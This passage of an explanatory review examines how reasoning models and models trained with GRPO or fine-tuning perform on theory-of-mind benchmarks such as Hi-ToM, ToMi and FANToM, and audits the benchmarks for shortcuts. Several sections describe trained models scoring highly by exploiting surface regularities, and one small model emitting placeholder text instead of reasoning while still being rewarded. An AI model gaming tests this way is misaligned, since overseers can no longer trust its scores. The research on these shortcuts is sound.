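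The best cap differed between models and benchmarks, so the researchers also tried a rule that adapts to each response. Their Slow-to-Fast method counts how often the model writes "wait", which often comes just before it rechecks its work or changes its approach. When the model is about to write "wait" for the third time, the program inserts a sentence that makes the model answer at once.

On Hi-ToM, Slow-to-Fast raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48.1% to 55.7%. It raised the score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, from 57.1% to 70.1%, but hardly changed Qwen3-32B's score. On ToMBench, the method had almost no effect on four of the five models and lowered the fifth's score by about three points.

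Gong and colleagues conclude that the models have the ability but use a poor reasoning strategy. They suggest that long reasoning helps in mathematics because a model can check intermediate results, whereas in social reasoning it adds noise and may replace a correct first answer. This explanation fits their results badly. The collapse occurs on Hi-ToM, where intermediate steps are easy to check because the benchmark has explicit rules about who knows and believes what. It is weak or absent on the benchmarks with more ambiguous questions.

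### Answers cut off by the output limit

Part of the collapse may have a simpler cause, the limit on output length. Gong and colleagues capped outputs at 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it. At roughly four to five characters per token, that is 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the range where R1's errors cluster. A chain that hits the limit stops before the model answers, so it would count as wrong even if the reasoning up to that point was correct.

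The claim that the limit cut off many answers is an inference from these numbers. Gong and colleagues do not discuss the possibility or report how many responses lacked an answer. But such cutoffs could explain several of their findings. Questions that name more characters would lead to longer chains, which would reach the limit more often. Slow-to-Fast and the caps would help by making the model answer before the limit. The best cap for Qwen3-32B on Hi-ToM was 2,000 tokens, only 48 below the general limit, so any benefit can hardly have come from shorter reasoning. If the limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning, greater effort would have left fewer tokens for the answer.

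Some evidence also goes against this explanation. Gong and colleagues describe the uncapped models in the capping experiment as having no token limit, although their scores are the same as in the main results. If those models had no limit, the clustering of R1's errors at one length would be a coincidence. Some wrong answers also came from reasoning errors, such as losing track of who saw a move. On ToMATO, where R1's errors do not cluster in the same way, the reasoning models still did slightly worse.

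Cut-off answers could therefore explain part of the collapse, but probably not every loss. Researchers could find out by counting how many wrong responses contain no answer, or by repeating the test with a limit of, say, 16,000 tokens.

The limit also affects another of the study's conclusions. Of the 240 fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, another 49 only with reasoning on, and another 39 only with it off. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that the modes have complementary strengths, and recommend choosing between them according to the question. But the reasoning mode may have missed some of the 39 because it reached the limit before finishing.

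Luck may also have contributed. If success in one mode were unrelated to success in the other, about 43 questions would still be right in both, not far below the actual 58.

### What fifteen answer options do to the reasoning

Most of the 15 containers listed with a Hi-ToM question may not appear in the story. In the green pepper story, only three do. When Gong and colleagues removed the list and had the models name the container themselves, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's score with reasoning on rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. These scores rose even though the test should be harder when a model can't guess from a list. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

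Gong and colleagues call the problem option matching. When given a list of answer options, a reasoning model tends to jump between them and look for something in the story that supports each one, instead of following the events in order as it does without the list. They contrast this with formal problems, where options often improve performance by narrowing the possibilities and giving a model something to check its result against, citing *Reasoning models are test exploiters* (2025) by Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown.

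The output limit could also explain the improvement. Reasoning about 15 containers is likely to take more text than following four or five events, so removing the list may let more chains finish. On either explanation, R1's original score understates how well it can work out these beliefs. Without options, it scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3 did with them.

Gong and colleagues developed Think-to-Match to keep the multiple-choice format without letting the options distract the model. The model first reasons without seeing the options. When it is about to finish reasoning, or to write "wait" for the third time, a program inserts the options and an instruction to choose one.

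This improved results on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, whose questions have many reasonable answers. One ToMBench question asks why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children play. A model that had not seen the answer options reasoned that the smile might mean she agreed to go to the park. None of the four options mentioned the park, so this reasoning did little to help the model choose.

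### Child tests and newly altered stories

De Haan and colleagues used much shorter stories and no long lists of options. They repeated the tests that van Duijn and colleagues had given to children and language models in 2023, this time with GPT-5 at high effort, R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude. Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could turn off, so it is the only one the study directly compares with and without reasoning. They scored both the answer and the explanation, and gave half marks for a response that was partly correct or that the model later changed.

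Nearly all the scores on the child tests were perfect. Grok 3 mini made the only error on the Sally-Anne tests, confusing what two characters knew in a second-order story. Claude did equally well on the Sally-Anne tests with reasoning on or off. On statements about nested mental states and facts in longer stories, it scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without. The tests are so well known, and these scores so high, that the results provide little evidence about what reasoning adds.

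The researchers therefore wrote new stories based on alterations Tomer Ullman used to test GPT-3.5 in 2023. In four stories, the character encounters a misleading or unreadable label or sign. In the other three, someone moves a flower while its owner, Adu, is at school. The table gives the percentage of marks each model earned on the two questions about each story.

| Change to the story | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok 3 mini |
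|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled box is transparent | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| The character cannot read the sign | 100 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| A trusted friend has said what is in the box | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| The character filled and labelled the box himself | 100 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| The flower is in a transparent bag, then an aquarium | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The flower is on a chest, then on a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
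| Adu hears about the move by phone | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Claude earned 10 of 14 marks with reasoning on and 7 with it off. The whole difference comes from six questions on which it got half marks without reasoning. This is too little evidence to estimate the size of the effect, and de Haan and colleagues say their study cannot quantify it.

Nearly every model got two stories wrong. In both, Adu comes back into a room where the flower is in plain view, so he should see where it is now. The models almost always answered that he would look where he had left it. In its reasoning, Claude wrongly described one of the stories as a "classic false belief task".

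De Haan and colleagues think the difficulty is visual, because people picture the room and notice at once that Adu can see the flower, whereas a model has to work this out from words. But a model that recognised the familiar plot and gave the usual answer would fail in the same way. The wording may also be part of the cause. Both stories end with the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and neither describes him looking around. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many people would give the intended answer.

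### More reliable answers or a new ability

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models more likely to use abilities they already have. They base this partly on work by Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), who compared reasoning models with their base models by giving each several attempts at a problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

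Yue and colleagues found that reasoning training mostly made models more reliable on problems the base model could already solve in some attempts. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 30% of attempts. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If training raises the success rate per attempt to 90%, the model will do far better on an ordinary test with one attempt per question, even though the base model would usually have solved the problem within ten attempts.

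Claude's answers about the box that Jake filled and labelled himself seem to fit this account. With reasoning off, Claude first answered that Jake would believe the label and expect Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys, because Jake had put them there. De Haan and colleagues infer that Claude could solve the problem but did not reliably find the solution. However, Claude's second answer began by telling the researchers they were right to question the first, so "Why?" may have served as a hint that the first answer was wrong. That would make the correction weaker evidence that Claude could already solve the problem.

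In its reasoning summaries, Claude sometimes listed the events and worked out what each character knew without being told to. This resembles the steps in SimToM prompts, which may be why reasoning models depend less on such prompts. However, De Haan and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always show what led a model to its answer.

Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Claude with reasoning off has been through the same training as Claude with reasoning on, so it is not a base model. A direct test would give a base model and its reasoning version many attempts at the same belief questions. If the reasoning version often solved questions that the base model never did, the training would have added more than reliability. De Haan and colleagues propose this comparison for future work and suggest using R1 and its base model.

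### Gains on false belief and losses on true belief

De Haan and colleagues also reprint benchmark results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper introducing thought tracing. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they include true-belief scores, which neither of the two 2026 studies reports separately.

The table shows results on ParaphrasedToMi, a version of ToMi reworded to make its surface patterns harder to exploit. The last column shows the strictest FANToM score, where a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a related set correctly.

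| Model | False belief | True belief | Balanced | FANToM, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 44.5 | 70.0 | 57.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.0 | 75.5 | 57.3 | 0.0 |
| QwQ 32B preview (reasoning) | 27.5 | 90.0 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 | 37.9 |
| o1 (reasoning), low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 | 28.3 |
| o1, medium effort | 96.0 | 45.5 | 70.8 | 30.2 |
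| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 | 37.9 |
| o3-mini (reasoning), low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 1.9 |

Most of the reasoning models did far better than the ordinary ones on false beliefs and worse on true ones. At high effort, o1 scored about 58 points higher than GPT-4o on false belief and about 31 points lower on true belief. Its balanced accuracy was 13.5 points higher, a real improvement but much smaller than the gain on false belief alone.

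o3-mini's balanced accuracy stayed at 64.0% when its reasoning effort was raised from low to high. Its false-belief accuracy rose by 37 points and its true-belief accuracy fell by 37, because the extra reasoning only made it more inclined to answer that the character was mistaken.

More reasoning effort helped o1. Its true-belief accuracy rose by 12 points while its false-belief accuracy stayed about the same, and its FANToM score also rose. This goes against a general rule that more reasoning harms performance on belief questions. It does not directly contradict o3's results on Hi-ToM, because the model and the stories are different.

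De Haan and colleagues see the FANToM results as further evidence for robustness, since a model gets no credit for a set of questions if it answers any of them wrong. This strict scoring rewards consistency, but like Kosinski's all-or-nothing scoring, it can also make a modest improvement look large.

Some reasoning models did poorly on FANToM. QwQ got none of the sets right, and o3-mini got almost none right. BigToM does not distinguish between the models, because they all scored between 93.6% and 99.2%.

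Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar imbalance with the 192 passages about moved objects. In their regression, reasoning variants did better than base models, with a coefficient of 0.74 for the log-odds of a correct answer (95% credible interval 0.10 to 1.39). But two further coefficients were negative, at −1.09 (−1.93 to −0.24) for false-belief passages that end in an action and −0.93 (−1.73 to −0.11) for true-belief passages.

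As with instruction tuning, the first coefficient may refer only to false-belief passages with "thinks". If so, the reasoning variants improved only where the verb suggests the right answer. For a false-belief passage with an action, the coefficients would sum to 0.74 − 1.09 = −0.35, which would lower a model from 50% to about 41%. For a true-belief passage with "thinks", the sum would be −0.19, which would lower it from 50% to about 45%.

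Log-odds scoring does not let models write out their reasoning before answering, so these figures do not show how well reasoning models perform in normal use. They also come from only two model families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, and the intervals are wide.

### A game for models released up to 2026

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 models released since May 2024, including Claude Opus 4.6 and other models from 2026, in a game that required them to act on what others believed. The more recent models were much better at recognising true beliefs when they could reason in writing.

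The model plays on a team with a character called B against two opponents. It reads who puts which object into which container and who enters or leaves the room. It then learns which player must name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model can pass without penalty, or give up half a point to tell someone what a container holds or ask someone about it.

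Suppose B sees a ball go into a bag and leaves. Someone then replaces the ball with a banana. If B will have to name the bag's contents, the model should tell B about the banana. If nobody has changed the contents, B already has the right answer, and the model should pass. The task includes equal numbers of both cases, so the score works like balanced accuracy, and a model that always told B would score 50%.

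Many models did poorly on this task when they had to choose an action without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.2-chat got 98.3% right, but Claude Opus 4.6 got only 60.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 56.7%. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all of Ackerman's tasks. Reasoning helped most when telling was a mistake, either because the teammate already had a true belief or the player who would answer was an opponent.

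In one scenario, B left after watching someone put an orange in the bag, and nobody touched the bag afterwards. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 told B about the orange, wasting half a point. With reasoning, it noted that B had seen the orange go in, and it passed.

Ackerman used two control experiments to find out what the models lacked when they answered without reasoning first. In the first, a list stated what each player knew or believed, so the model only had to choose an action. The average score of seven of the more capable models rose from 64.3% to 97.4%. In the second, the models read the ordinary scenario and answered in one word what B believed was in the container. Six models averaged 99.7% on false-belief scenarios, again without written reasoning.

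These models could therefore state a character's false belief immediately but often failed to use beliefs when choosing what to do. Llama 2 had a similar problem in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Written reasoning seems to help by putting the characters' beliefs into the text before the model acts, much as Ackerman's list does.

However, a model could have passed the test behind the 99.7% score by naming the last object B saw before leaving, because Ackerman asked what B believed in many scenarios but scored the answers only where that belief was false. The six models averaged 95.0% on a separate question, whether B knew for certain what was in the container, which included scenarios where B's belief was false and scenarios where it was not.

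Reasoning also helped models recognise when they lacked information. In some scenarios, the model's own character leaves the room while others stay behind, so the contents of the container may have changed and the model should ask its teammate. Without reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at deciding when to ask, but with it, some did as well as the ten human participants.

Ackerman also made the scenarios longer. Adding changes in what the characters knew or believed lowered scores on some tasks, with or without reasoning. Adding events that changed nobody's beliefs made little difference to models that answered immediately, but lowered the scores of models that reasoned in writing. Ackerman suggests that the additional text gave these models more chances to confuse themselves. This is a milder version of the problem that Gong and colleagues describe, and the best reasoning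 models in Ackerman's study still solved nearly everything.

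## Training directly on belief-reasoning tasks

Developers train general reasoning models mostly on mathematics and programming, so any improvement on belief questions is a side effect. Researchers have also trained models directly on belief questions, and training on a few thousand of them has raised scores by 40 points or more. This training usually rewards only the right answer, so a model can easily learn the regularities of a particular test.

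### Stories with known answers

This training needs thousands of questions with reliable answers. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes ExploreToM, a program that generates them. A language model first proposes a setting with characters, rooms, objects and containers. The program then builds a plot from a fixed list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something. Each action has rules for how it changes the world and the characters' beliefs. If Charles enters the kitchen while Anne is there, the program records that he is in the kitchen, that Anne knows this, and that Charles knows Anne is there. The program takes the answers to first- and second-order questions from this record.

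The program searches for plots that a chosen model gets wrong, and a language model can then rewrite them as more natural stories. In a check of 100 questions for each version, human answers matched the program's 99% of the time for the original plots and 89% for the rewritten stories.

Few story plots test theory of mind unless someone selects them for that purpose. Sclar and colleagues call a question interesting if its answer depends on which character it asks about. When they randomly generated plots from the three actions in ToMi (entering, leaving and moving an object), between 78% and 87% of the stories had no interesting questions. A model could answer every question about such a story by tracking the object and ignoring the characters.

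### Rewarding the better answers in a group

The most common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model reads a story and a question and writes several responses, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A program then scores each response. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses per question. Each response got 1 point if it put its reasoning and answer between the required markers and −1 if it didn't. It got another 2 points if the answer was right and −2 if it was wrong. An answer in the wrong format counted as wrong, so the total was 3, −1 or −3.

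GRPO then compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward of the response − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight responses. Two are right (reward 3), five are wrong but in the right format (reward −1), and one is in the wrong format (reward −3). The mean reward is (2 × 3 − 5 × 1 − 1 × 3) / 8 = −0.25, and the standard deviation is about 1.98.

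| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 2 | 3 | 1.64 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 5 | −1 | −0.38 |
| Wrong format | 1 | −3 | −1.39 |

The update makes the two right responses more probable and the other six less probable. To keep each step small, GRPO stops pushing a response's probability further once it has moved too far from its old value. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO therefore depends on the model getting some questions right by itself.

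The advantage applies to the whole response, so if a model reasons badly but still names the right container, the update makes the bad reasoning more likely too.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the right answer to each question more probable, without sampling or rewards. In most of these experiments, the training examples contained no reasoning, so the tuned model learned to answer immediately.

Sclar and colleagues used this simpler method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 79,700 ExploreToM questions. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM and from 75% to 81% on BigToM. On OpenToM, its score rose from 0.39 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score stayed close to zero on FANToM, whose conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens, whereas the training stories had at most 300. The gains were largest on ToMi and Hi-ToM, whose stories consist of the same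 kinds of events as ExploreToM's. ToMi accuracy also depended heavily on how many of the training stories required theory of mind.

### High scores with almost no written reasoning

Lu and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including a 7B version for very long texts. The training set had 2,000 Hi-ToM-style questions, none above third order, and 1,200 questions from ExploreToM. The table gives percentage accuracy on 600 new fourth-order questions and on ToMi, which was not in the training set.

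| Model | Fourth order: untrained | Fourth order: GRPO | Fourth order: fine-tuned | ToMi: untrained | ToMi: GRPO | ToMi: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| 1.5B | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 54.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| 3B | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 47.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| 7B | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 54.7 | 74.0 | 80.9 |
| 7B, long texts | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 54.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

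GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the same fourth-order questions. After training, a model with half a billion parameters scored about 40 points higher than GPT-4o, and model size made little difference to these scores.

After training, the 7B model's responses were about as long as before, but those of models with 3 billion parameters or fewer were much shorter. The 1.5B model's responses shrank by 88% as its Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse".

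In one printed example, Ella leaves a room where a tomato is in a red envelope, and the others then move the tomato several times. The models were asked where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks it is. The long-text 7B model went through who left when and correctly answered "red envelope". The 0.5B model gave the same answer, but in place of its reasoning it copied the words "reasoning process here" from its instructions.

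It is less clear that the 3B model collapsed. GPT-4.1 rated its reasoning for coherence and accuracy, and the average rating rose from 0.42 to 0.60 out of 1 during training, even though the responses became shorter. The long-text 7B model's average rating rose from 0.52 to 0.72.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning was useful by giving it to GPT-4o-mini, which scored 30.5% on the fourth-order questions without it. GPT-4o-mini scored 91.8% with the long-text 7B model's reasoning, and 77.3% when the final sentence was removed. With the 3B model's reasoning it scored 76.2%, or 55.8% without the final sentence. However, removing the final sentence does not always remove the answer. In the tomato example, an earlier sentence states that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope, so GPT-4o-mini could have repeated that.

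Supervised fine-tuning matched or outperformed GRPO in most cases, without any training in reasoning. But it reduced the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, almost to zero, while GRPO lowered them by less than three points. This is probably because a model trained to give only short answers stops writing out its calculations.

### Large gains on the training benchmarks, little elsewhere

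In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested whether such gains carry over to less similar questions. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, using a method similar to GRPO that compares rewards across a whole batch of questions. They held out two tests from training. One was OpenToM, which has longer and more natural stories. The other used FANToM's conversations but asked the model to list every character who knew a given fact, instead of choosing between two answers.

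| Trained on | ExploreToM | FANToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (step-by-step prompt) | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | 82.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 54.4 | 91.5 | 41.7 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 85.1 | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.1 | 92.0 | 81.2 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Training on a benchmark raised the score on that benchmark by 28 to 65 points. Scores on OpenToM hardly changed, and neither did scores on the list questions, even after training on conversations from the same source as those questions. A model that had learned to work out who heard what should have been able to answer the list questions too.

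Part of the jump on FANToM may come from a change in which answer the model gives by default. Before this training, the model scored 27% on questions with two options, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have had a systematic bias toward the wrong option. Training could have reversed that bias without improving anything else.

Training on more varied data did not help on OpenToM, where the model trained on all three benchmarks did no better than the others. *XToM* (2025), which covers belief questions in several languages, reports more robust results after fine-tuning on two datasets together, but the models had trained on the kinds of questions in the test.

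### Why the fourth order became the easiest

The untrained model in Sarangi and Salam's study did worse on nested questions. Training reversed this pattern. After training on the first three orders of Hi-ToM, the model did best on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training data. Another version, trained only on fourth-order questions, did worse than the untrained model on first-order ones.

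Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model exploited some pattern in the way Hi-ToM builds its stories, but they do not identify it. One possibility, suggested by the green pepper story, is that the model always names the place where the object was when the first character left the room, whichever characters the question mentions. In that story, Sophia leaves first, while the pepper is in the blue bottle, so this rule always gives the blue bottle as the answer. That is right for every fourth-order question, because such a question names four of the five characters and so always includes Sophia or Jacob, who both left while the pepper was in the bottle. A first-order question names one character, and the rule is right only for those two. The last row of the table gives the rule's accuracy over all possible questions about the story.

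| | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| Trained on orders 1–3 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| Trained on order 4 only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| "Where was it when the first character left?" | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 |

The scores of the model trained on fourth-order questions follow the same slope as the rule's, but are slightly lower. This match shows that a rule that ignores the question's wording can produce the reversed pattern. It does not prove that the model learned this rule, because the comparison uses only one story, and other Hi-ToM stories have several scenes or characters who talk. The model trained on orders 1 to 3 must have learned more than this rule, because it got 73.3% of the first-order questions right.

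Fourth-order accuracy is therefore poor evidence that training taught a model to nest beliefs. The same is true of the fourth-order scores in Lu and colleagues' study, which used stories from the same generator.

### An audit of eight benchmarks

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for such rules systematically. They showed a language model a small sample of questions and answers from each benchmark and had it propose rules that might give the right answer without reasoning about minds. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the benchmark. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an option or the words it shares with the story, predicted the correct option.

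Four of the eight benchmarks failed: ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM. The four that passed were OpenToM, ToMATO and two that combine text with video (MMToM and MuMA-ToM).

In ExploreToM, 58% of the questions ask for a room, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. The other 42% ask for a container, and naming the last one mentioned is right 72% of the time. Using both rules works out to about 87% accuracy overall. In a typical story, Evelyn moves a typewriter to a plastic storage bin, and the question is where she will look for it. Because she moved it herself, the answer is the last container mentioned.

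Some of the other shortcuts apply to questions of fact rather than belief. In ToMi, the rules are to name the final container when the question contains "really" or "now" and the first container when it contains "beginning". These are the correct ways to answer questions about where an object is or was, but they don't help with the belief questions. They do make a high overall score less impressive, since Zhong and colleagues put the rules' combined accuracy at 75%. One of the FANToM rules also concerns questions of fact.

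The Hi-ToM rule is the most damaging, with a reported accuracy of 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions. Zhong and colleagues describe it as naming the object's location when the "outermost" character leaves. Taken literally, this rule fails on the green pepper story, because the pepper's location when Lucas leaves is the wrong answer to where Lucas thinks Jacob thinks it is. Using the last-named character's exit instead fails when the question reverses the two names. The program they ran probably used a slightly different rule, perhaps the object's location at the earliest exit by any named character.

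A benchmark that passes the audit may still have shortcuts, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. The audit can only test rules that a language model proposes, and a model trained on the benchmark may learn rules that are harder to put into words.

### Reinforcement learning with and without thinking

Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 7B on benchmarks that had passed. They compared supervised fine-tuning on the answers, GRPO with written reasoning, and GRPO in which the model had to answer immediately. In the table's rewritten stories, GPT-5 made a small change that reverses the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike".

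| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuned | GRPO, no thinking | GRPO with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| ToMATO | 67.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| OpenToM second order, trained on first | 45.7 | 65.3 | not tested | 74.3 |
| ToMATO second order, trained on first | 62.2 | 81.7 | not tested | 84.8 |
| ToMATO, trained on OpenToM | 67.5 | 56.8 | not tested | 70.4 |
| ExploreToM, trained on OpenToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | not tested | 71.0 |
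| OpenToM, rewritten stories | 46.0 | 66.0 | not tested | 81.2 |
| ToMATO, rewritten stories | 68.0 | 73.8 | not tested | 85.3 |

GRPO with thinking scored highest on every test. On ordinary OpenToM questions, it beat fine-tuning only on second-order and attitude questions, since both methods scored 95% on first-order questions.

The rewritten stories are the most informative test. A model that relied on the wording of the original would tend to repeat its old answer. From the two accuracies one can calculate the smallest possible share of correctly answered originals that the model also got right after the change:

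minimum share = (original accuracy + rewritten accuracy − 1) / original accuracy

For OpenToM, this is 79% after GRPO with thinking, or (0.891 + 0.812 − 1) / 0.891, and 59% after fine-tuning. So the GRPO model changed its answer in more than three-quarters of the cases where the relevant fact changed.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning and reasoning together. Reinforcement learning alone cannot explain it, because the version trained without thinking did worse than the fine-tuned model. But reasoning alone might explain the advantage on the last six tests, where the fine-tuned model answered without writing out steps and they didn't run the no-thinking version. A model fine-tuned on examples of good reasoning would have been a useful comparison, but they left it out because such examples are expensive to collect.

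In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write a single if-then rule before answering, such as that Noor will pour from a pitcher if she thinks it holds oat milk. Fine-tuning on examples of such rules gave an average of 61.4% over four benchmarks, below the 66.7% from fine-tuning on answers alone. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, models that wrote rules averaged 74.2%, against 67.0% for those that reasoned freely. Writing rules therefore helped when training rewarded the answers that followed, but not when the models only imitated example rules.

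Oh and colleagues' reward checked that the response contained a rule with the word "if", but not whether the rule made sense. They then added the rules to the stories they gave GPT-4o-mini. Rules from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer lowered its accuracy, although writing such rules had usually raised those models' own scores. Rules from the larger models mostly helped. As in Lu and colleagues' study, a small model's score could rise even though what it wrote was of little use to another reader.

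### Where the disagreement comes from

Lu and colleagues report that gains from training on belief-reasoning tasks generalise, but Sarangi and Salam report that they do not. Zhong and colleagues report that the gains generalise when the training data have no shortcuts. Model size does not explain the disagreement, because all three groups trained Qwen 2.5 7B.

The choice of held-out tests explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Lu and colleagues tested on new questions from the same sources as the training set and on ToMi, whose stories resemble Hi-ToM's. Sarangi and Salam also found gains on Hi-ToM, the test both studies used, with fourth-order accuracy reaching 94% after training on lower orders. They found no transfer to OpenToM or the list questions, neither of which Lu and colleagues used.

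Training data matter too, but the evidence is less clear than Zhong and colleagues suggest. When they trained the 7B model on ExploreToM, all three methods reached 94–96% on that benchmark, but accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%. GRPO with thinking scored lowest on ExploreToM, 1.5 points behind fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues attribute these results to shortcuts in the ExploreToM data. Yet Sclar and colleagues had raised Hi-ToM accuracy by 29 points by training on ExploreToM data, so shortcuts in the data need not always prevent transfer. They used a different model that started from a lower score, and a very large training set with balanced story types.

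Training on clean data did not transfer much to other benchmarks either. Training on OpenToM raised scores by 2.9 points on ToMATO and 9 points on ExploreToM. But ExploreToM failed the audit, so a model could have made the 9-point gain without tracking beliefs any better.

The ranking of GRPO and fine-tuning may also depend on training settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the model. Lu and colleagues set fine-tuning's learning rate 20 times as high as GRPO's and found fine-tuning at least as good. Zhong and colleagues used the reverse ratio and found GRPO better. The two methods need different rates and the batch sizes also differed, so the rates alone do not show that either comparison was unfair. But Oh and colleagues, who used the same rate for both methods, found no consistent winner. With 7B models, GRPO with free reasoning scored about 3 points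 higher than fine-tuning on OpenToM and about 3 points lower on Hi-ToM. With 14B models, it scored half a point lower on OpenToM and 9 points higher on Hi-ToM.

The results agree most clearly that training on belief questions reliably helps a model answer more questions of the same kind, including somewhat deeper or reworded ones, but that scores on a different benchmark improve little or not at all unless its stories closely resemble the training stories. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one family of small models.

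### What a score means after training

Lu and colleagues infer from the small models' results that a benchmark may not require the reasoning it was meant to test. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites the result as a reason to consider current benchmarks unsuitable for studying true machine theory of mind.

The missing written reasoning alone does not justify that conclusion, because a model can work something out without writing it down. Several models in Ackerman's game named a character's false belief in one word almost without error, and the 0.5B model that copied "reasoning process here" might in principle have tracked everyone's beliefs internally. Its ToMi score is stronger evidence that it did not. It got 85.8% of the fourth-order questions right but only 54.3% on ToMi, whose belief questions stop at the second order. A model that had learned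 to track fourth-order beliefs should have done better on ToMi.

A benchmark with shortcuts can still be useful for comparing models that were not trained on it. Zhong and colleagues make this distinction and object mainly to training on such benchmarks. A model that was not trained on Hi-ToM has not been rewarded for using the benchmark's regularities, although it may use some of them anyway.

It is hard to know which models have not been trained on belief-reasoning tasks. In Sarangi and Salam's study, training on 900 questions raised a 7B model's Hi-ToM score from 44.4% to 82.9%. That gain is far larger than any from step-by-step prompting on Hi-ToM, and larger than the gap between any ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart in Gong and colleagues' comparisons. If a developer's training data included even a small number of such stories, a new model's score could rise by as much, and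 nobody outside the company could tell this from a general improvement in reasoning about beliefs.

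## Small changes to the test and what they show about the gains

Outsiders rarely know what a developer trained a model on, but they can change the test. The most informative change reverses the right answer while barely altering the story. For example, Kosinski's story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" can be changed to make the bag transparent, so that Sam can see the popcorn. A model that tracks what she knows should switch its answer to "popcorn", while one that follows the familiar plot should still answer "chocolate".

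True-belief controls use the same logic, but they are a standard part of the test, so a model may have learned them too. Altered stories change details that stay the same in the usual versions, such as what the bag is made of or whether Sam can read.

### Ullman's eight changes

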